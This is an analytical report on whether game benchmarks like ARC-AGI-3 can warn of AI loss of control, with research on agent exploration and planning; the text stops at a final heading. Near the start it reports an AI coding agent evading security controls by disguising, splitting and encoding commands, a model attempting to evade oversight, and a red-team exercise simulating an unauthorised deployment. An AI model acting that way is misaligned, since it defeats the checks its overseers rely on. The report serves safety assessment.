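METR considers more than capability when it assesses risk. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses the findings of the 2026 risk assessment under the headings of motive, opportunity and means. As part of the assessment, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic. He was told to imagine that he was a malicious version of the company's model, Claude, and to find a way to launch an unauthorised AI deployment without getting caught. This kind of exercise is meant to find holes in the company's defences, which no test of the model alone would reveal.

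### The propensity-and-access view

Two systems with identical scores can pose very different risks. One might have access to a company's servers and a tendency to work around restrictions, and the other might have neither. The argument for looking beyond capability runs as follows:

1. A capable system causes a loss of control only if it also behaves in a way that undermines control, through misalignment or some other malfunction.
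2. It must also be able to reach something important, because people gave it access or because it obtained access itself.
3. Behaviour and access can change while capability stays the same.

It follows that no capability score, whether from games or from realistic work, can give the warning alone.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reflects the first premise. It says that the most commonly discussed scenarios require systems that are much more capable than those of the time and that use their capabilities in ways that undermine control. A system could use them that way because somebody designed it to or because of a technical fault.

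An incident at OpenAI illustrates the third premise. As miclchen relates it, an internal coding agent kept getting "Access Denied" errors, guessed that security controls were causing them, and tried to get past the controls by disguising its commands, splitting them into pieces and encoding them. OpenAI found that the developer's instructions had encouraged this behaviour. Changing the instructions made it less frequent but did not eliminate it. Rewording a prompt doesn't reduce a model's ability to evade security controls, so a capability test would probably not have shown the improvement.

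A high score and bad behaviour can also be reported together. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* covered the launch of GPT-6 Astra, which had just set a record on ARC-AGI-3, and reported that the model sometimes tried to evade oversight. The article advised people to read the benchmark results and the disclosure together. Readers could not have learned about the evasion from the score alone.

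The most developed account of access comes from Stix and colleagues, who divide it into three parts:

- The deployment context is the combination of a place and a use. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps it choose targets are both in a military setting, but only the second is in a high-stakes context.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities that a system has for affecting the world. A system with no email account can't send email, however well it writes.
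- Permissions are what people authorise a system to do with its affordances. A system might be able to open a social media site and read it, but have no permission to post.

The advice is to keep AI out of some high-stakes contexts, give it only the affordances a task needs, and grant it the fewest permissions that suffice. People can follow this advice without knowing exactly how capable a system is.

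Stix and colleagues concede that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be ideal, but they think too little is known to build one. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities a system would need to cause a loss of control, or on what those capabilities consist of. Some think a system would have to be able to copy itself, for example, and others don't. No one has established how much of a capability is too much, either. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind based one on whether a model had substantially accelerated AI progress. Dangerous combinations are even harder to identify, since a system might be below the threshold on every capability and still be dangerous because of how its capabilities work together.

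These gaps affect game scores as much as they affect any other measurement. Nobody knows whether a model becomes dangerous at a score of 30% on ARC-AGI-3, at 81%, or at a level of ability that the test can't measure.

Stix and colleagues still treat capability as part of the risk, however. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control if misalignment or an ordinary malfunction set it off. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to erode the restrictions they recommend, because a restricted system is less useful. They also think that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them more access, or find unforeseen ways around the restrictions. This last possibility brings them close to the generality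 view, since unseen games are supposed to test, among other things, whether a system can get around an unfamiliar barrier. The two views still differ on whether a score means much without knowledge of a system's behaviour and access.

### Game scores in an inability argument

Some companies and researchers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it can't do the harm, so the risk is low. This is called an inability argument. It is attractive because, if it works, nobody has to establish what the model tends to do or how well the safeguards perform.

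*Safety Cases* (2024) sets a high standard for such arguments. The developer has to show that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model could not copy itself to outside servers and survive there. The argument has four parts:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the strategies that the model could use. It might steal a password, rent a server and earn money to pay for it.
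2. The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model, meaning that it gives it extra training, to bring out its full ability on the proxy tasks.
4. The red team is good enough at finding strategies that the model, or a malicious user, would be unlikely to think of one that it missed.

If the model still fails the proxy tasks, the developer concludes that it could not do the harm. METR reasoned this way about OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, as miclchen recounts. The model had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes, which METR considered well short of what autonomous AI research or rogue replication would require.

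Games could serve as the proxy task in the second step. This would require that any model able to do the harm could also play the games. If that is true, a low score rules out the harm. A high score removes this reason for thinking the model is safe, but does not establish that it is dangerous.

The third step is a particular problem for games. To show that a model can't do something, testers should train it for the task as hard as they can. ARC Prize tries to do the opposite and discounts gains from preparing a model for its games in its official results. An official score is therefore the wrong kind of evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it may understate what the model could do after more training. But that training would also make the games less new to the model.

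People who hold the generality view could accept a low score as evidence of inability if testers had tried hard to raise it. In March 2026, this reasoning would have been reassuring about every leading model. By December it could no longer apply to the best models, but it might still apply to one such as Inkling 2 Small, which did badly on the games.

On the real-work view, the claim at the second step is probably false. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.5% on the games, but its time horizon was already about 12 hours, according to miclchen. A model that knows a lot about servers might be able to take one over even if it is bad at puzzles designed to exclude everything it knows. ARC Prize's own account of reasoning models, which ties their abilities to their knowledge, makes this more plausible. Supporters of this view would want proxy tasks that involve real computers.

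Those who emphasise propensity and access can accept the logic of an inability argument, since a system that can't do harm is safe whatever it tends to do. But they question the threshold, because nobody knows how low a score has to be without agreement on which capabilities are dangerous, alone or together. They would also expect the argument to be temporary. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability but later ones will need other arguments, because capabilities will eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. A developer then has to argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm or that the model would not attempt it, and a game score does not support either claim.

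### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five points, and evidence could shift each of them:

- Which skills the games measure. The generality view needs high scores to reflect exploration, planning and the discovery of rules. If agents can win by some narrower method, a high score says much less about how they would cope elsewhere.
- How new the games are to the model. The less new they are, the more a high score may reflect preparation.
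- What the harness adds. If the software around a model accounts for much of its success, as GPT-6 Astra's results in two harnesses suggest, a low score may reflect a poor harness, and the reassurance disappears.
- Whether scores lead or lag. A warning has to come first. If agents were already doing long, valuable work on their own while they were failing at the games, the real-work view gains a great deal.
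- Whether the skills matter for control. Even a perfect measure of general ability would be a poor warning if loss of control depended mostly on how systems behave and what they can reach. It would be a better one if learning quickly in strange surroundings helped a system get past the restrictions that people had placed on it.

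## Whether the games isolate exploration and rule discovery

An agent could score well at an unseen game because it remembers more, reads the board more accurately or has seen something similar before, even if it is not especially good at exploring or working out rules. Several research groups have built tests that control for one or more of these advantages.

### The cost of finding out

When an agent explores, it gives up the best result it already knows how to get. Suppose an agent in a brewing game has a recipe that earns 60 points a round. An untested recipe has a one-in-four chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns 20, so trying it once earns 40 on average. After that, the agent can use whichever recipe is better, which earns an average of 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70 points a round. With n rounds left, trying the new recipe earns an average total of 40 + 70(n − 1) points, while keeping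 the old one earns 60n. Trying the new recipe is therefore better on average if more than three rounds remain.

To discover a rule, an agent has to form a hypothesis, choose an action that could prove it wrong, and revise it when the result doesn't fit. *Learn2Play Bench* includes a game in which the player serves dishes to a king and infers his tastes from what he accepts. Kimi K3 compared the accepted dishes from two rounds and ruled out sourness. When the king then accepted a dish that wasn't hot, the model also ruled out temperature and tested saltiness next. In one GPT-5 Mini run, the agent served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of its five rounds, even though the king sometimes rejected it.

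A score can rise without any improvement in this process. Suppose a game has eight switches, one of which opens a door. The player turns on any set of switches and presses a button. The door opens if the right switch is on alone, and a lamp lights if it is on along with others. A careful player tests four switches, then two, then one, and opens the door in three or four presses. A player that tries the switches one at a time needs 4.5 presses on average. A player that has seen many such games, and guesses that the designer chose the red switch, may need only one. All three score 100% if the test counts only wins, and if it counts presses, a player that guesses correctly ranks first without having explored.

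A designer can tell these players apart by colouring the switches at random, which makes guessing by colour useless. With 64 switches, the careful player needs six or seven presses, while a player who tries them one at a time needs more than 32 on average. ARC-AGI-3's scoring penalises players who try options one at a time, and its ban on familiar symbols is meant to stop those who guess from appearance.

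### Learning over repeated attempts

*Learn2Play Bench*, published in October 2026, measures whether agents improve at 20 unfamiliar games with practice. The games are in text, so performance doesn't depend on vision, and many of their rules conflict with what a player would expect. The agent knows its goal and which actions it can take, but not the rules. It plays 15 of the games for five episodes each and the five hardest for ten each, and it can use what it learned in earlier episodes. The researchers ran three trials of each game, with nothing carried over between trials.

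They expressed every score as a percentage of a reference score, which in 14 of the games is the highest score possible, and reported four measures:

- Peak is the agent's best episode in a trial, averaged over the trials.
- Mean is its average over all episodes.
- Learning gain is the average of the last few episodes minus the average of the first few (two at each end of a five-episode game, three at each end of a ten-episode game).
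- Learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

Each of the five hard games counts three times, so together they weigh as much as the other 15. All eleven models played through OpenCode, a harness that lets a model write and run programs. For comparison, 21 to 30 college students played each game without AI or code.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
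|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | 19.8 | 5.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | 17.1 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | 10.7 | 2.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | 15.7 | 3.72 |
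| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 3.66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| All human participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest peak and mean scores of the models, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most, probably because Opus 5.5 started higher and had less room to improve. If scores rose steadily, a model's early average was about half its gain below its mean, and its late average was about half its gain above it. By that estimate, Opus 5.5 went from about 50 to 73 and Qwen from about 39 to 64.

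Opus 5.5 may have started higher because it guessed some rules from general knowledge or planned better with the rules it had. It may also have explored so well in the first episode that it had less left to learn in later ones, which would make it look like a slow learner. None of the four measures therefore isolates exploration. General knowledge and learning within an episode clearly contribute to scores, since Claude Opus 5 still averaged 36.6 in a simpler harness that wiped its memory between episodes.

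The researchers separated learning a rule from memorising moves by taking the ten games that reshuffle menus, guests or layouts between episodes and running a second version in which nothing changed. Of the seven models they compared in OpenCode, Claude Sonnet 5 learned fastest when the same situation repeated, at 4.90 points per episode, but second slowest when it changed, at 2.23. Claude Opus 5 slowed only from 4.10 to 3.51. Much of what Sonnet 5 had learned was apparently specific to one menu or layout. An agent can therefore do well on an unfamiliar game that stays the same on every attempt while learning very little about its rules.

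People seem to take more risks than agents. The best human records beat Opus 5.5 on peak score but fell well behind it on mean score, as one would expect of players who keep trying new ideas. In the games that never change, the researchers compared the top three people with Claude Opus 5 under six methods of handling memory. Moves in consecutive episodes had a similarity of 0.54 for people and 0.66 for the agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a drop in score, people set a personal best in the next episode in 13 of 39 cases (33%), compared with 52 of 238 (22%) for the agents. Thirty-nine cases are too few to rule out chance, and the human players were students who earned bonuses for the highest scores, which gave them a reason to take risks. The researchers also picked the best human in each game by peak score, which favours lucky players. The average participant's peak was lower than that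 of ten of the eleven models.

Agents sometimes stopped exploring too early. In GemForge, where the player combines ingredients to make gems, one Opus 5 run concluded after several failed attempts that it should "never combine tier-3 gems". It then repeated a plan worth 426 points in a game where 791 are possible. Another Opus 5 run tried only one fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. The instructions it carried into a later episode ruled out combinations it had never tested.

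### Exploring without a task

Another way to isolate exploration is to give the agent no other task. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) let agents explore three text worlds for up to 100 steps: a household, a world of science experiments and a crafting game. Each world had a list of checkpoints, such as places, important objects and uses for objects. Coverage is the share of these checkpoints that an agent reached or observed.

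Small open models covered little. Qwen3-4B averaged 28.5%, and its coverage fell to 18.8% after Ye and colleagues trained it with rewards for completing tasks. Such rewards give no direct credit for exploring, so the training may have taught the model to go straight for familiar solutions. But Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.5%, so even in 2025 not every model had this weakness.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether the exploration was useful. They gave the same player, the original Qwen3-4B, a summary of what each agent had found and had it attempt tasks in that world. Exploration by Opus 4.5 raised the player's success rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points, while the player's own exploration lowered it by 2.2 points. Because the player was always the same, the difference had to come from the summaries, although Opus 4.5's may have been clearer as well as based on better exploration. Even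 without a separate exploration phase, Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks when rewards alternated between tasks and coverage, compared with 73.9% with task rewards alone.

Coverage measures how much an agent explores, but an agent can touch every object in a room without understanding how any of them works. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding more directly. In each of 43 small grid worlds, the player first experiments for as long as it likes, without scoring points. It then faces one of three tasks: identify what a mask is hiding at the end of a recording, spot when one of the world's rules changes, or turn part of the grid into a target pattern. The 43 worlds and three tasks make 129 problems, and finding one winning sequence of actions by chance would help little with most of them.

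The researchers recruited 517 people and tested five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People outperformed every model on all three kinds of task. The human score was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, chosen to represent a person making an effort. People also experimented differently. Resetting the world and waiting made up about a quarter of their distinct actions but less than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds.

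Resetting and waiting are good experiments, even though they achieve nothing by themselves. Waiting shows what happens without interference, so a player in the five-square game could wait to find out whether the door runs on a timer. A reset lets the player repeat a sequence with one change, and people did tend to replay similar moves after resetting. Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that nobody has yet shown that more resets would make the models learn better.

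### Finding something and not using it

Exploration is wasted if the agent ignores what it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*. In ordinary computer tasks, they planted the complete solution where the agent was likely to see it, for example in a file called solution.sh in its working folder. They then counted how often agents came across it and how often they opened, ran or requested it.

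On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the three models tested found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. The gap was far wider on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps. gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task" in 97.5% of AppWorld runs but called the command in 0.5%.

In some settings, more reasoning led agents to use the solution more often. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort, but on AppWorld it hardly ever did at any effort level. On a set of programming tasks, adding a file-editing tool improved the agents' results but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool follow habits from training and start editing before looking around.

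An agent might also notice the file and leave it alone because copying the answer looks like cheating. Such restraint would be welcome for control, but it would lower the usage rate just as overlooking the file would.

### Why models failed at ARC-AGI-3 in the spring

Leading models had a similar problem with ARC-AGI-3 when they were still scoring below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) examined 160 replays of public games together with the models' reasoning. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a written solution to each game, and a person checked the findings.

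Most often, a model identified what an action did but inferred no useful general rule from it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth, another button had dipped the container in paint. It never inferred that it should rotate the container and then dip it to reproduce a pattern in the corner, and it scored 0%.

Both models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout and wasted moves on that theory. Prior knowledge lowered the score in this case, so it can hurt performance as well as help it.

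A model could finish a level while misunderstanding its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions under the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered from that mistake. In general, Opus 4.7 settled on a theory too early, while GPT-5.5 came up with more ideas, including correct ones, but didn't commit to them. Their scores of 0.18% and 0.43% don't show this difference.

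Some of these failures may have been failures of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning and, in long games, its oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. An agent that forgets why it made a move will find it hard to revise the hypothesis it was testing. The official scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came from the standard harness, so it is unclear how many of their failures were due to poor reasoning and how many to forgetting.

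### Taking away the pictures and giving away the rules

Perception may have been another obstacle. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is meant to remove it by presenting 70 games as short strings of text, often a single line. As in ARC-AGI-3, the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many of the games have a creative mode where the player can experiment without using up its moves. This mode usually starts from a different position, so the player can't find a solution there and copy it.

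One of the public games shows what the sandbox is for. The player has learned to build a bridge, but it is too short to cross a triple barrier. In creative mode, the player discovers that standing on a certain symbol while building makes the bridge three times as long. The experiment makes no progress towards the goal, but it teaches the player what they need to know. *DiG-bench* counts only wins, so such experiments don't lower the score, whereas ARC-AGI-3 would penalise the extra moves.

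Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, and the weakest of the eight models tested in the basic harness won one. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt. Together, the eight models won nine of the 20 hardest games. That number is low partly because Battleday and colleagues had ranked the games by how hard they were for machines. *Schema* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won more of the 21 public games with a new harness than with the basic one.

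Battleday and colleagues also checked that the games test discovery by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, without any advice on strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 when it had to find the rules itself, and almost stopped using creative mode. Its planning, memory and reading were therefore good enough for nearly every game once it knew the rules. The experiment doesn't show whether, without the description, the model had collected too little evidence or had misunderstood the evidence it had.

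Finally, the researchers rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.40% on the official test, finished every level of all five. It took a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. The comparison is imperfect because some of ARC's puzzles are spatial and can't be translated exactly into text. The researchers also counted a game as won if any of the model's runs won it. The text format removed obstacles of perception, and their basic harness removed obstacles of memory by preserving the model's reasoning between moves.

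Even so, a model that almost completely failed ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026 could already discover rules of roughly that kind under easier conditions. The later jump in scores probably exaggerates how quickly this ability grew. That is a serious fault in an early-warning indicator, because anyone reassured by the low spring scores would have underestimated what the models could do.

### What later models have overcome

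By September 2026, most of the weaknesses that ARC Prize had described in May no longer held back the best model on these games. GPT-6 Astra could hardly have scored 99.9% with the provider adapter if it had still carried false theories from one level to the next, and it used too few moves for brute force to be a likely explanation. According to ARC Prize, in a different harness that let it run code, the model wrote a program to navigate the maze game tu93, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. It also tested its hypotheses in a fairly pure form, by writing a program to compare its predictions with what happened on the board.

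There is less evidence that models have improved at revising a belief after bad information. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han et al., 2026) tested models on 474 games in which the model knows the rules but has to find something hidden, such as a sequence or a graph, by asking questions. In one version, the game answers the second question wrongly and corrects the answer a turn later. This lowered success rates much more than adding irrelevant text did. The models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than Astra, so newer ones may do better. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't show whether they do, because its deterministic games never give the player false information and then retract it.

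The models that Warrier, Engländer and their colleagues tested are also well behind the current best, so the results are more useful as a list of weaknesses to check for than as a description of agents in December 2026. Premature certainty appeared in a more recent model. Both GemForge runs came from Claude Opus 5, which scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July.

### An experiment that would separate the skills

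Testers can largely separate exploration from perception by using text, and from memory by giving the agent a complete record of its moves. Prior knowledge is harder to remove, because an explorer needs some of it to decide what is worth testing. In the game with eight switches, a player with no expectations would have to consider whether the door depends on the order of the presses or the time of day, and could never test every possibility. Testers can use random colours or counterintuitive rules to make prior knowledge unhelpful, but they can't remove it from the agent entirely.

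Exploring and working out rules are also closely connected, since a good experiment usually starts from a hypothesis. But testers could partly separate them by extending Ye and colleagues' method of giving one agent's findings to another. Two models could each explore a set of new text games for the same number of steps, while the testers save complete records instead of summaries. Each model would then play every game several times from a fresh start: with its own record, with the other model's record, with no record, and with the written rules.

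If both models play better with A's records than with B's, A is the better explorer. If A beats B when they use the same records, but not when both have the written rules, A is better at inferring rules from evidence. If A still beats B with the written rules, A is better at planning or execution. The games without a record would show how well each model plays using only prior knowledge and what it learns during play. Repeating everything with pictures would measure the effect of perception.

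A model may get more out of its own record than another model would, because it chose the moves to test its own ideas. The testers would need many games to distinguish such effects from chance. Still, proponents of the generality view could use the experiment to track how much a model's exploration helps other players. This would be a better measure for them than total score, because better visual perception, memory or planning could not easily explain a rise in it.

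## Whether the games test planning and credit assignment

Gemini 3.1 Pro won nearly all of the text games in *DiG-bench* once it knew the rules, so its planning was good enough for puzzles of that size. An AI system acting outside human control would have to plan over much longer periods and work out which of its own decisions, some perhaps days old, had led to a success or failure. How well unseen games test these abilities depends mostly on how long the games last and whether players can recover from mistakes.

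### Searching inside a model of the game

A player that knows the rules can plan without making a move. It needs a model that predicts the effect of each move, and a way to search that model. In breadth-first search, a simple method, the player lists every state it could reach in one move, then every new state it could reach in two, and continues until it finds the goal. This guarantees a shortest route. In the five-square game, a state consists of the player's square and whether the door is locked, so there are at most ten states and the search finds the six-move solution almost immediately. If the player's model leaves out the lock, the same search returns "move right twice", which fails.

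Some agents now write such models as computer programs. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a complete, searchable log of their moves in the public ARC-AGI-3 games. In the game m0r0, the player steers two blocks through a maze. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that predicted the effect of each move, extended it when later levels added switches, and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. The agent scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

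If two blocks can each stand in 100 places, they have only 10,000 joint positions. A search that never revisits a position checks at most that many, even though four possible moves allow about 10^30 sequences of 50 moves. A computer can do this in moments, so the difficulty in such a game is almost entirely in getting the rules right. Success shows that an agent can plan when it can write the rules as a short program, which is much harder to do for a company's staff and computer systems.

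Planning with an inaccurate model of the game can be worse than not planning. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to predict the next screen of several Game Boy games, then had an agent choose its moves by comparing the predicted screens. The agent completed 3.4% fewer tasks than it did without the predictions, which were too inaccurate to be useful. Testers can measure the accuracy of predictions separately from their usefulness. In *Mind-Studio* (2026), a language model plays Atari games with a program that previews where each possible action would lead. The paper reports both how often the previews match the real game and how often they help the language model make progress.

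### How errors add up

As calculated earlier, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps if any mistake ruins the task. If the agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes, only the rest ruin the task, so it completes n steps with probability (1 − 0.01 × (1 − c))^n.

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
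|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Repairing nine in ten mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many. Either change raises the length of task the agent completes half the time from 69 steps to 693. An agent could therefore become capable of much longer tasks by getting better at checking its work, without getting better at choosing individual moves.

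The formula is too optimistic because some mistakes are permanent, such as dying in a game with only one life. Mistakes also cluster, because an agent that misunderstands a rule will keep acting on it and may use it to check its own work. Claude Opus 4.7 did something like this in ARC-AGI-3 when it carried its theory about teleporting from one level into the next.

How often an agent should check the results of its actions depends on how predictable its environment is. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares agents that observe the result of each action before choosing the next with agents that write a full plan before they start. An agent that checks after every action can react to surprises, but it may lose direction because it has no set plan to follow.

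### Planning one, five or ten moves ahead

*Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues, July 2026) varied this directly with three small maze games built in GVGAI, a framework for running simple video games from written rules. In the easiest game, the player walks to an exit. In the second, the player must first fetch a key to open the exit, and the hardest has two coloured keys and two matching doors. Each game has five levels, on grids from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10. The mazes were new, but the models were given a description of the rules, so they had little to discover.

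The researchers asked four small open Qwen3 models to plan their next one, five or ten moves. The table shows how often the models won.

| Model size (parameters) | 1 move | 5 moves | 10 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3% | 39.2% | 54.2% |
| 4 billion | 18.3% | 37.5% | 38.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 18.6% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| All runs | 17.8% | 26.2% | 31.0% |

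Some runs never reached a win, a loss or a time limit, often because the model got stuck in repetitive reasoning or gave an unreadable answer. Planning further ahead made such runs slightly less common, but that explains only part of the gain in win rate, because the win rate among runs that did reach an end also rose, from about 23% to 37%. Jiwatode and colleagues argue that asking for a longer plan makes a model check that its route leads somewhere. Letting the models reason at length before they answered had a larger effect, raising the win rate from 7.8% to 43.3%.

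These mazes are deterministic and only the player moves, so a model loses nothing by making ten moves without checking the maze in between. Jiwatode and colleagues expect that moving enemies or blocked routes would make such plans fail, and they recommend plans that include conditions for stopping early. The models tested are also far smaller than the ones that now lead on ARC-AGI-3. The study supports the modest conclusion that, even in a game with known rules and no surprises, looking ahead is a separate skill that some models lack.

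### Why distant rewards teach little

Planning looks forward from a decision, and credit assignment looks back from a result. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm typically makes each action more or less likely according to the rewards that followed it. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight. The discounted return from step t is:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its value, and a reward 500 steps away counts for about 0.7%. An action that earns 1 point 500 steps later therefore gets less credit than one that earns 0.01 points on the next step. As a rule of thumb, an algorithm can learn from delays of up to a small multiple of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

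Setting γ to 1 would give distant rewards their full weight, but it would also add noise, because an action's return would include later rewards that the action had nothing to do with. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, showed that when these unrelated rewards vary a lot, the ratio of learning signal to noise falls in inverse proportion to their variance.

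In one of their tasks, that variance was 630, a standard deviation of about 25 points. Suppose that an early action adds 10 points at the end. Someone who already suspected that action would need about 50 attempts with it and 50 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. The algorithm starts with no information about which action matters, so it has to evaluate all of them at once.

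### Tests that isolate credit assignment

Hung and colleagues built a task called Key-to-Door to study this problem. The agent starts in a room with a key, and picking it up earns no immediate reward. It then spends a long time in another room collecting apples for points. Finally, it reaches a door, which opens onto a reward only if the agent has the key. Walking to the door is always the best action at the end, so the agent only has to learn that picking up the key was worthwhile.

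Ordinary agents with no discounting could learn to pick up the key when the apples gave nearly the same total reward each time, but they did worse as that total varied more. Hung and colleagues' method used the agent's memory. When an agent at the door strongly recalled an earlier moment, the algorithm added the value the agent now expected to the reward recorded for that moment, as if picking up the key had been rewarded immediately. Their agent learned to pick up the key reliably, while the comparison agents did not.

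Later researchers adapted the task. The version in *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (2021) lasts 15 steps in the key room, 90 among the apples and 15 at the door. Its designers can change the noise without changing the average reward, since an apple could be worth 1 point every time or 10 points one time in ten. *Decision Transformer* (2021) found that methods that learn from whole recorded attempts could solve a version of the task, while a standard method that passes value back one step at a time did poorly.

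*Contrastive Retrospection* (2022) tested agents on a version of Key-to-Door that required multiple keys instead of one. Several methods that could handle a single key failed as the number of keys grew. One was a powerful exploration algorithm, and its failure is good evidence that credit assignment is a separate problem from exploration. Researchers still use Key-to-Door, most recently in *Look Back* (2026).

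The *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* includes an even simpler test, the umbrella problem. Only the agent's first decision matters, and up to 100 steps of irrelevant events follow before the outcome. Another version adds up to 100 irrelevant features to what the agent sees. In the suite's baseline results, a standard algorithm called DQN did quite well on credit assignment but extremely poorly on exploration and memory, a difference that a combined score would have hidden.

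The suite's memory test also shows how a training method can limit what an agent learns. The agent sees a signal at the start and has to act on it at the end. One agent did well with delays of up to 30 steps and no better than chance with longer ones, because its training algorithm looked back exactly 30 steps.

In longer games, designers often avoid the problem by adding small rewards along the way. According to *PokeRL* (2026), agents trained by reinforcement learning can complete roughly the first fifth of Pokémon Red using many such rewards. This is weak evidence about credit assignment, since the designers have already worked out which actions deserve credit.

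### Reading back over a record

Discounting applies to algorithms that adjust a network's weights, and it still matters to developers who train language models by reward on long tasks. But a language model playing a game usually learns without changing its weights, by reading its notes or log and reasoning about them. If the harness has kept the log, the model can read an entry from 500 steps ago as easily as one from five steps ago.

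This makes some of the classic tests trivial. A language model that finds a locked door will probably remember the key in the first room after one failure, because it knows what keys are for. The five-square game is a fairer test, since nothing about a blue square suggests a lock. The model has to find the relevant entry among thousands and then tell a cause from a coincidence, usually after only a few attempts.

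Fox and colleagues tested something close to this in NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. Each agent played five episodes in a row and either kept a complete log of all of them or relied on its own notes. In the first episode, the log helped only a little. Over five episodes, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and Kimi K3's averaged 11.3% and 5.1%. An agent's best score tends to rise with more attempts even if it learns nothing, but the agents without the log had just as many attempts, so the log itself must have helped.

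It is less clear what the agents learned. All five episodes used the same random seed, the number from which the game generates its dungeon, so an agent could have improved by remembering where the stairs were, without identifying which of its decisions had got it killed. Playing the fifth episode in a new dungeon would help distinguish these explanations.

A record is also of little use if it contains too little feedback. In a game modelled on Civilization, the player divides resources among areas such as technology, diplomacy and the military, and receives only a final score. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGA* that language-model agents can't improve from that score alone, because it doesn't show which of their many choices mattered. An agent they designed to learn across games did better in its fifth game than its first on all four maps they tried.

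### Long games that models already know

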